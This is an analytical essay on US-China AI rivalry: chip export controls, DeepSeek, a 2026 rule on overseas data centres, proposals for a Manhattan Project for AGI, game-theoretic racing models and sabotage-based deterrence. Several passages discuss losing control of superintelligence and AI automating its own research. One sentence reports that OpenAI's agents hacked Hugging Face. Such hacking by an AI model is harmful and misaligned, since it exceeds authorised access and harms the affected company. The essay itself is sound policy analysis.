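Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries", though he also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the model and said it was invigorating to have a new competitor. His company soon said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut off AI trade and research cooperation with China, and other members of Congress asked the White House to restrict the H20 as well.

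R1 was a modest technical advance, because OpenAI already had a system about as good. It surprised Americans because a Chinese company had built it, apparently for very little money. R1 therefore changed American beliefs about who was ahead much more than beliefs about what AI could do.

### One model, two conclusions

Critics of the controls took R1 as proof that the controls had failed, since a Chinese company was a few months behind the leader after more than two years of restrictions. The controls may even have helped China by forcing its engineers to economise. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) links the restrictions to China's ability to innovate under constraint, through models that need less computing power and software that gets more out of permitted chips.

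Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, drew the opposite conclusion in an essay that January. He argued that the cost of training a model of given ability falls every year, and that DeepSeek's savings roughly fit this trend. Because companies spend such savings on training stronger models, he argued, whoever has the most chips still has the advantage. Supporters of tighter controls could also point out that DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. On this view, R1 exposed a gap in the first rule that BIS had already closed. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had said in 2024 that money had never been his problem and that the ban on advanced chips was.

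I think much of the disagreement is about what the controls are for. Suppose an American laboratory has 100,000 chips, a Chinese one has 10,000, and building a dangerous military system takes 40,000. Someone then publishes a method that cuts the requirement to a quarter, or 10,000 chips. The American laboratory keeps its tenfold lead in computing, but the Chinese laboratory can now build the dangerous system.

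Sullivan had asked for a large lead, and BIS had spoken of keeping military capabilities out of China's hands. Efficient training methods are a much bigger problem for BIS's goal than for Sullivan's. Even for Sullivan's goal, R1 did not reveal how well the controls were working, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with all the chips it wanted.

### Selling chips to China again

The Trump administration first tightened the controls. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, which left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. In May, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule but warned companies that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's, could break American law.

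By July the administration was preparing to allow H20 sales to China again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and other officials argued that Chinese companies could already get chips as good or better. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, replied that the H20 far outperformed anything China could make, according to Shorouk News' *لجنة في الكونجرس تنتقد السماح ببيع رقائق إنفيديا للصين*. Both men accepted that AI chips mattered a great deal, but they disagreed about how close China was to matching American ones.

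In August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. In December he approved sales of Nvidia's H200, which is more powerful than the H20 but not the company's best chip, in exchange for 25 per cent of the revenue. Six senators from both parties had just proposed the SAFE Chips Act, which would have blocked licences for at least 30 months for any chip more powerful than those already allowed. *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2025) quotes one of the senators, Pete Ricketts, crediting America's lead in "the AI race with communist China" largely to its computing power.

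From December 2025 to May 2026, the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). Deliveries may have been far fewer, because the Chinese government restricted purchases. Nvidia disclosed this to American regulators in August 2026.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that such sales keep China dependent on American technology, while a ban gives Huawei a protected market. Amodei thinks China will build its own chip industry in any case, and that American chips only help its AI companies in the meantime. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) sets out both positions. Each man has a commercial interest in his position, because Nvidia would earn revenue from the sales and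 Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

Beijing's restrictions on the H200 support Amodei on one point, because a government that limits its own companies' purchases is trying hard not to become dependent. They lend less support to his view that sales give China a big boost, since China doesn't benefit from chips that Beijing keeps out. Chinese chipmakers meanwhile attracted plenty of money. Shares in Moore Threads rose about 500 per cent when it went public in December 2025, while the H200 was still off limits.

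Rendall and colleagues see the loosening of the controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Huang would answer that selling chips is a way to win the race. But the administration probably did not believe that a decisive strategic advantage was close, because a government that expected AI to settle the balance of power within a few years would be unlikely to allow chip sales to its rival in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

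### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting time on them in other countries. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of several American cloud companies, and that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. Three gigawatts was roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024.

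The US government acted against the practice almost two years later, during a scandal. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American investigators suspected Megaspeed of smuggling some of the chips to China, and some officials suspected her of spying. China denies that she is a spy, Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion.

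BIS released its rule on 16 November and put it into force three days later. A supplier now needs a licence for advanced chips that it knows will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s, and DeepSeek's cluster for V3 was nearly three times that size.

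The rule gives existing data centres above the limit 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for companies headquartered in the United States, and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

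The legal basis of the rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips is open to challenge. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously advised that renting out computing power was outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer, and had backed a bill to give it authority over such rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also points out the announcement's odd statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as evidence of a split within the government.

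During Huang's 11-day absence, Nvidia announced that it would stop shipping the H200 and some other chips to China. It then reinstated him at Trump's urging. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, Huang told House members in a closed meeting on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Two days later, Huang told a Senate committee that he did not believe Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them.

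Congress is considering several bills, which The Business Times describes in *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. One would let Congress block chip export licences as it can block arms sales, and another would require advanced processors to report their location. Such laws would make it much harder for a president to trade the controls away in talks with Beijing.

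### China's countermeasures

China has responded to the controls mainly by restricting materials and companies that the United States depends on. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips made by the American company Micron. On 2 December 2024 BIS announced another round of controls (*Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which American industry needs for electronics and weapons.

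In October 2025 China went further and claimed the right to license some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and motors. The United States already made a similar claim over foreign goods made with American technology. China suspended these measures and the ban on the three minerals that autumn as part of a trade truce.

The November 2026 rule put the truce at risk. On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition", The Straits Times reported in *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked for talks. The suspension of the minerals ban was due to expire later that month, so Beijing could retaliate by letting it lapse.

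Beijing had reasons to wait. Xi was about to host Trump in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* cites Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, who argued that divisions within the Trump administration gave Beijing an incentive to stay close to the president. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, the Chinese scholar Chen Hong likewise blamed the rule on domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles". Although Global Times is a state newspaper, this explanation is conciliatory, because Beijing has less reason to treat a measure as proof of a hostile plan if it thinks the measure came from a quarrel in Washington.

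### Who gains from talk of a race

Some critics think companies and officials talk about a race because the talk gets them the policies they want. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) attacks what it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by giving up safety rules to lead in AI. Abiri argues that this belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that regulation slows innovation, and that going faster makes the country more secure on balance. He rejects all three, and disputes the first by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months.

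Abiri argues that the belief survives because it serves companies, which prefer to avoid oversight, and politicians, who like a simple story. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and, in the same submission, asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted work. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, and supporters said that without it the United States would lose to China. The moratorium never became law.

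Rendall and colleagues draw on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for their doubts about a Chinese race to superintelligence. He goes further than they do in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), where he argues that many promoters of the race story stand to gain through investment, lighter regulation or influence, and that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes this passage. Rendall and colleagues also cite *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), which he wrote with Liu, Snell and Hashim.

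The chip controls do not fit this objection well. They cost Nvidia, America's most valuable chip company, a great deal of money, and it fought them. Officials adopted them before ChatGPT made AI companies powerful in Washington, and cited concerns about weapons and surveillance. China and the United States would be military rivals even if no company had ever mentioned AGI. Beijing also behaves like a rival. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons.

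Companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies. OpenAI cited it to ask for less regulation. Huang cites America's need to lead when he asks to sell chips to China, and Amodei cites the same need when he asks the government to block those sales. Their disagreement suggests that talk of a race does not decide policy by itself. Officials can also discount the companies' arguments. Senator John Kennedy said he did not consider Huang "an objective, credible source" on chip sales.

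Lobbying seems to have affected particular decisions. A bill to give American buyers priority in buying advanced chips was dropped from the defence budget after Huang met Trump in December 2025, and the approval of the H200 followed within weeks. Nvidia's lawyer told Congress that two Chinese companies, Alibaba and ByteDance, had also commented on the proposed conditions for the sales, and that he had passed their views to the government. The data-centre rule came out four days after Huang fell.

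None of this proves that lobbying was decisive. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) called the rule "long-awaited", so officials had probably been working on it well before the scandal, and Trump had his own reasons to want a trade deal. But developments in AI don't easily explain the timing. Between 2025 and 2026 Washington restricted a chip, allowed it, allowed a better one and then closed off the rental market, while its officials kept saying that America had to stay ahead. Beijing has to guess American intentions from such measures, which must be very hard when policy changes with the fortunes of one company's chief executive.

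## The proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI

In 2024 two American publications proposed a government crash programme to build AGI before China could, a much more ambitious step than chip controls. Both modelled it on the Manhattan Project, in which the United States secretly built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The first was *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June. In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made the programme its top recommendation.

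Aschenbrenner presents the project mainly as a prediction. In *IV. The Project*, he compares the coming years to early 2020, when American officials played down Covid for weeks and Congress then appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He expects each new generation of AI to convince more scientists, executives and officials that AGI is close. He also predicts a frightening demonstration at some point, perhaps an AI that hacks critical systems by itself or helps a novice make a biological weapon. The discovery of Chinese spies in the leading laboratories might also force the government to act. He expects the mood in Washington to change around 2026 or 2027 and the project to be under way by 2028 at the latest.

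Aschenbrenner thinks the companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, without the government having to nationalise them, and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He sees no alternative, because a start-up cannot keep Chinese intelligence out and no chief executive should command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world.

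The Commission published its report on 19 November 2024 with 32 recommendations, according to the technology news site MeriTalk. It defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, an online discussion, quotes the Commission's request for broad authority to sign multiyear contracts. The Commission did not set out a specific investment plan.

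One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that countries quick to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. He also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military. The Commission was still pressing lawmakers for the programme the following February, according to Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025).

### What Washington has done since

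Congress has not created the programme. The closest government effort in name is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. He told the Energy Department, whose national laboratories grew out of the wartime project, to combine the government's supercomputers and scientific data on one platform. The department is to train scientific models on the data and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors.

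The Genesis Mission uses AI to speed up science, whereas Aschenbrenner's project would build AGI. The order does not merge the AI companies or move their researchers to a secure site, and it provides no new money, which only Congress can appropriate.

Companies are spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project anyway. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats Aschenbrenner's estimate that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP at their peak, equivalent to about $100 billion a year today. Investors had committed roughly that much a year to Stargate, a private data-centre venture led by OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The magazine calls Stargate a step towards Aschenbrenner's project, but Stargate lacks the features he cared about most, government command and protection from spies.

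Other decisions by the Trump administration look nothing like a crash programme, even though Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In early 2025 his cost-cutting office targeted all probationary federal employees, which, according to Rendall and colleagues, meant dismissing most of the government's AI staff. The administration also approved the sale of advanced chips to China.

Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, so his forecast may still come true. But one of his triggers has arguably occurred already. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, but the hack did not lead the government to take charge of the laboratories that autumn. Officials have become more interested in AI, as he predicted, but they have not concluded that a government project is necessary.

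### The argument for racing

Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case for racing in another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*. It rests on five premises:

1. AGI is near, and superintelligence will follow soon after.
2. The first state to build it gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The rival will race whatever the other side does.
4. The leader can win the race and keep its lead.
5. The winner can control what it builds.

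Someone can favour racing without being certain of all five premises, because the alternative might be terrible. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence could watch every citizen and command a perfectly obedient robot army, which would make his rule permanent. But a fact that supports one premise can undermine the next, as critics emphasize.

They mostly accept the first premise for the sake of argument. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence by 2030. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, although estimates have since moved much earlier. If the later date is right, a government that starts racing now could alarm its rival for two decades before there is anything to win.

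### Would the winner dominate everyone else?

Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead is the Gulf War of 1991. A coalition led by the United States defeated Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be as decisive.

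But unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome them with sensors that find submarines, tiny drones that sabotage launchers, and much better missile defence. He points to Iran's 2024 attack on Israel with about 300 drones and missiles, of which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent. If all of them had carried nuclear warheads, the 1 per cent that got through would have caused three nuclear explosions. A defence with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each missile would stop all 300 in only about one attack in 20.

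He answers that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. Two independent shots at each missile, each with a 99 per cent chance of success, would stop all 300 about 97 per cent of the time. But a good decoy may fool every interceptor in the same way, in which case the shots would not be independent and extra ones would add very little.

James Fearon's doubts in the RAND collection matter because decoys and the other countermeasures he lists could make all of an attacker's methods fail together, and no rehearsal would reveal this. Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if we assume that we cannot now conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Nobody could have imagined viruses before modern medicine, but biological warfare is now a real danger.

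That is a fair reason to take superintelligence seriously, but it does not show that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence. Fearon does not need to prove that it never could, because a government considering a disarming strike has to be almost certain of success, and he gives good reasons why it would not be. Fear of such a strike is still dangerous because, as Rendall and colleagues note, it could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

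The advantage may also require a lead of more than one generation of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe AI capability in numbered levels. Level 30 might defeat level 15 but not level 29, whereas advocates of racing seem to assume that one level will defeat everything below it. They also draw on a 2023 paper by Ding and Dafoe for the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. If robotics advances slowly, the leader may have excellent designs but no quick way to manufacture them.

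### Would China race, and could America stay ahead?

Aschenbrenner writes about what will happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party recognizes the importance of AGI, which implies that it had not done so by 2024. He advises Americans to assume a full Chinese effort anyway, because he expects the advances that alarm Washington to alarm Beijing too. There is still little evidence that Beijing is racing to AGI.

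An American crash programme would probably alarm Beijing more than any of those advances, so the third premise could become self-fulfilling, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn. They do not say what a state should do if it is certain its opponent will race regardless. They consider that situation unrealistic, but many advocates of racing think they are in it.

Aschenbrenner himself gives some of the best reasons to doubt the fourth premise. He estimates that China added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He expects Chinese factories to produce adequate AI chips, though at higher cost. He also says that security at American laboratories is so poor that China could steal their methods and models. The government project is supposed to fix the security problem through vetting, surveillance and physical protection.

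His critics doubt it would be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which AI companies reach level two or three, while only level five would stop a powerful state's most determined efforts. A rival can also train on the outputs of the leader's public models, as OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of doing.

However, AI that automates AI research might widen a small lead faster than rivals could copy the leader's advances. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this possibility and call the question open. They are also Rendall's co-authors, so the two papers' agreement is not independent confirmation.

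### Could the winner control it?

Nobody in this debate claims to know how to control a superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's answer is for the United States to have a lead of about two years, so that it could use part of that time for safety, for example by delaying for six months at a critical point. He admits that a two-month lead would leave no margin. The fifth premise therefore depends heavily on the fourth.

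Advocates can also argue that slowing down would improve safety less than it seems, because researchers need powerful models to study, and such models may be able to do some of the safety research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Much of their work also consists of testing for dangerous abilities and hidden goals, and finding a problem is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

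Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the people controlling the system would have the same advantage over other Americans as the United States would have over China, which would make a coup much easier. Aschenbrenner trusts the Constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders, and he notes that the armed forces could already seize power if they wanted to. But he also warns that a dictator with a robot army would no longer have to fear a mutiny, which would be equally true of an American president with such an army.

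### How the premises defeat one another

Katzke and Futerman do not try to show that the premises are false. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They then ask what would follow from an American project:

1. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, the project threatens the survival of the Chinese state, even if Americans want it only for defence.
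2. China understands this. If it did not, it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
3. China can try to steal the project's work. If it succeeds, the American lead disappears.
4. If the project is too secure to rob, China has a reason to attack it before it is finished, with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even a limited nuclear strike.
5. If the project survives, the United States has to control a system that can overpower the armies of great powers. Such a large advantage probably requires very sudden progress, which leaves the least time to learn how to control it.
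6. If that works too, a handful of people hold overwhelming power over their own country.

The project can be a trap because of the third and fourth steps: security that makes theft less likely also makes an attack more likely. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out. China might not grasp the importance of superintelligence, but then there is no race. The United States might hide its progress, but data centres on this scale use too much power and too many chips to conceal. Or China might expect to win and so see no need to attack, but that requires a very close race, in which neither side can slow down for safety without falling behind.

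Even so, they don't think states are doomed to race. They regard the situation as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and being left behind 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text makes clear which game they mean.)

A state can use these figures to calculate how much it needs to trust its rival. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10*p* for restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing. Restraint is better whenever *p* is greater than one in nine. On these numbers, an agreement would still make sense even if inspectors missed many violations.

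But the result depends on how bad a government thinks it would be to be left behind. If it rates that outcome at −50 instead of 0, it needs to be about 86 per cent sure that its rival will show restraint before doing the same. Advocates of racing think that being left behind means permanent subjection, so they will choose a similarly low number. They can agree with advocates of restraint that this is a stag hunt and still disagree about whether to race.

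Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the other game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, and revise it in two steps. They first lower the value of a mutual race because of its dangers, and then lower the value of racing alone because a decisive advantage is doubtful. They care about the order of the numbers more than their size:

| Outcome for one state | As advocates of racing see it | After counting the dangers | After doubting a decisive advantage |
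|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

They say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the last column. Strictly speaking that is right, but racing still never does worse than restraint. It ties with restraint if the rival holds back, and it gains 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore still race. Their conclusion holds only if cooperation brings further benefits, or if a state that holds back makes its rival more likely to do the same. They argue for both.

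### The best reply

Someone who still favours racing can cite one of Katzke and Futerman's own examples. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance that building superintelligence ends in loss of control. If they hold back, they see a 20 per cent chance that China builds it, which ends in either loss of control or Chinese domination. If they consider these outcomes equally bad, they will choose to build superintelligence because the risk is lower.

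The example leaves out the risk that the American project provokes a war. Racing remains the better choice only if that risk is less than about 10 per cent. The example also treats the chance of a Chinese project as fixed, but Katzke and Futerman want an agreement that would reduce it. If that chance fell below 10 per cent, racing would no longer be the better choice.

Aschenbrenner thinks no agreement could stop a race to superintelligence, because if a lead of a few months is decisive, a country could win by cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union had little to gain from cheating when they cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, since each kept thousands of weapons. Katzke and Futerman answer that inspectors could see the giant data centres a superintelligence project would need. They acknowledge that detection will become harder if better methods reduce the computing required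 or let developers spread it over many sites.

I think the best objection from supporters of racing is to the second step of the trap. Katzke and Futerman treat awareness as nearly all or nothing, with China either ignoring superintelligence or understanding the threat well enough to consider war. But a government could easily believe in superintelligence enough to spend billions on it and not enough to bomb a nuclear power. Even Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research. They think this could change if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. The danger of attack would then be greatest near the end of the race, and a country that was well ahead might get through that period.

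Aschenbrenner would use such a lead to offer China a deal once it knew it could not win. China would accept limits on superintelligence in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China will not attack first and will then give in. They also doubt that an administration with so little interest in AI safety would use its victory to enforce safety rules.

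The reply supports a modest policy better than it supports a Manhattan Project. The United States can protect its laboratories and try to stay ahead without announcing a sprint to superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman themselves say that seeking a general technological advantage does not require such a sprint. Openly declaring a crash programme would remove the ambiguity that makes a Chinese attack unlikely. Some strategists would instead use the threat of sabotage to deter both countries from attempting such a project.

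### The original Manhattan Project

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The US government reacted slowly. Enrico Fermi, whose experiments were essential, waited months for $6,000 in funding. In 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible, but an American committee ignored their report for months. The full effort began that December.

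The fear of a German bomb was reasonable but mistaken. In 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and left the research to a small civilian effort, which never produced a working reactor. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, eventually employed more than 100,000 people. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

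Work on the bomb continued. Historians know of one scientist who left Los Alamos over this, the Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat. He wrote in 1985 that some colleagues stayed out of scientific curiosity, some because they hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. He also recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test and three before Hiroshima.

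The Manhattan Project counts against the idea that a government can race as a precaution and stop if its rival turns out not to be racing. By late 1944 the project had other purposes, and many people had a stake in finishing it. An AGI project would acquire new purposes even faster, since its product would be useful for almost everything. An advocate of racing can fairly say that Roosevelt could not have known in 1941 what Germany would decide in 1942, and that ignoring the danger would have been reckless. The United States was also at war, which gave it a use for the bomb after the German threat had gone.

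The bomb did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage either. The American monopoly lasted four years, and during that time, in 1948, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The American arsenal was small then, so this is an imperfect test of what a monopoly can do. As for the trap, Soviet leaders learned of the project from spies inside it and copied it instead of attacking it. Stalin had run a modest bomb programme since 1943, and he turned it into a crash programme after Hiroshima. The Americans had begun their project because they feared a race with Germany, and it started a real race with the Soviet Union.

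## The proposal to deter rivals by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a great power would sabotage a rival's Manhattan Project for superintelligence before it could finish, and that if both sides understand this, neither should dare to begin one. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, when the paper came out.

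Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival building a superintelligence would endanger every country if it lost control of the system, and could dominate the others if it kept control. A government can therefore want to stop the project without knowing which will happen. Katzke and Futerman treated this temptation to attack as a reason not to start a race, but Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to threaten sabotage openly and rely on that threat to deter rivals.

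The main worry in "Superintelligence Strategy" is an "intelligence recursion", the extreme form of AI R&D automation in which AI systems design their successors with no human researchers involved. The paper gives the example of an AI that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if these copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year, and a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

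Their example of an escalation ladder has five steps:

1. espionage against the rival's AI developers;
2. covert sabotage of the project;
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply;
4. physical attacks on the same targets;
5. broader hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

Every step above the first is a *preventive attack*. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller uses this term for force, or something close to it such as a cyberattack, that a state uses to weaken a rival before a possible conflict or to remove a threat altogether. As precedents, Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed striking the Soviet Union before it grew too strong, and that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. These cases show that people consider preventive attacks when they fear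 a rival's rise, but neither attack took place, and both countries built nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM is already the default because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and would push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. They say no treaty is necessary because governments only have to recognise the situation they are in.

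Hendrycks and colleagues still want governments to maintain the standoff. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences, which kept each of them vulnerable to the other. Under the proposal, states would similarly agree to leave their AI projects unfortified, make clear to each other how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to buy time rather than last for decades.

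The threat can deter a rival only if five conditions hold. The rival must know which actions would trigger sabotage, and the threatening state must be able to detect them. That state must also be able to stop the rival's project, and the rival must believe that the state would do so. Finally, the rival must expect to be safe if it holds back.

### Where to draw the line

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing" problem, because a country can approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Suppose AI does 60 per cent of a company's research in spring, 80 per cent in summer and 95 per cent in autumn, while a human manager approves every project. The company could deny throughout that its research is fully autonomous.

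*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a line at fully automated research also comes very late, leaving a rival almost no time to respond if superintelligence follows quickly. Moving the line back to the abilities that make such research possible would not solve the problem. A model that gets better at programming probably also gets better at AI research, so a ban on improving at AI research would block much ordinary progress. Even developers have trouble predicting how good their next model will be at a particular task, and they can make a model more capable after training ends.

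Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threshold for sabotage can be somewhat vague. They note that American generals have indicated that the United States would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. But they accept that a threshold such as "AGI" would be too vague.

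The comparison with the power grid is imperfect because the two governments may disagree about whether research has been automated at all, whereas both would notice a national blackout and be unsure only how bad it had to be to cross the line. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, for instance at advanced chip factories or the concentration of computing power needed for frontier models. Governments could monitor these more easily, but they would have to give up or postpone many of AI's benefits.

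### Seeing an advance inside a company

Satellites can show where a data centre is and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to design a new model. Companies automate AI R&D internally, on the same sort of equipment they use for ordinary business, so a rival might miss an advance or believe one had happened when it hadn't.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine Hendrycks edits, makes this the main objection to MAIM. Arnold argues that chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to progress by themselves, because a better algorithm, a new model design or a more efficient way of learning from data can matter as much. He cites reports that DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, even though the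 company had already publicly described the underlying model. Officials could miss a company that hides its methods even more easily.

A government could just as easily make the opposite mistake and see a rush to superintelligence where there is none. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud-computing service, and the US government thinks they are for building superintelligence. A government may also spread false information to understate its progress, while companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate theirs.

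Arnold thinks China could track its rival's AI progress more easily than the United States could, because security at Western laboratories is poor and Chinese companies work under a state with far more power to watch people. American analysts can study the models that Chinese companies release openly, but they learn little from them about work still in progress. The United States would probably have to guess more often, so it would be more likely than China to act on a false alarm.

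More spying would reduce the guesswork, but an agent who can find out how close a laboratory is to automating its research may also be able to steal the method. The laboratory's government cannot tell whether the agent was sent to monitor its progress or to help a rival get ahead.

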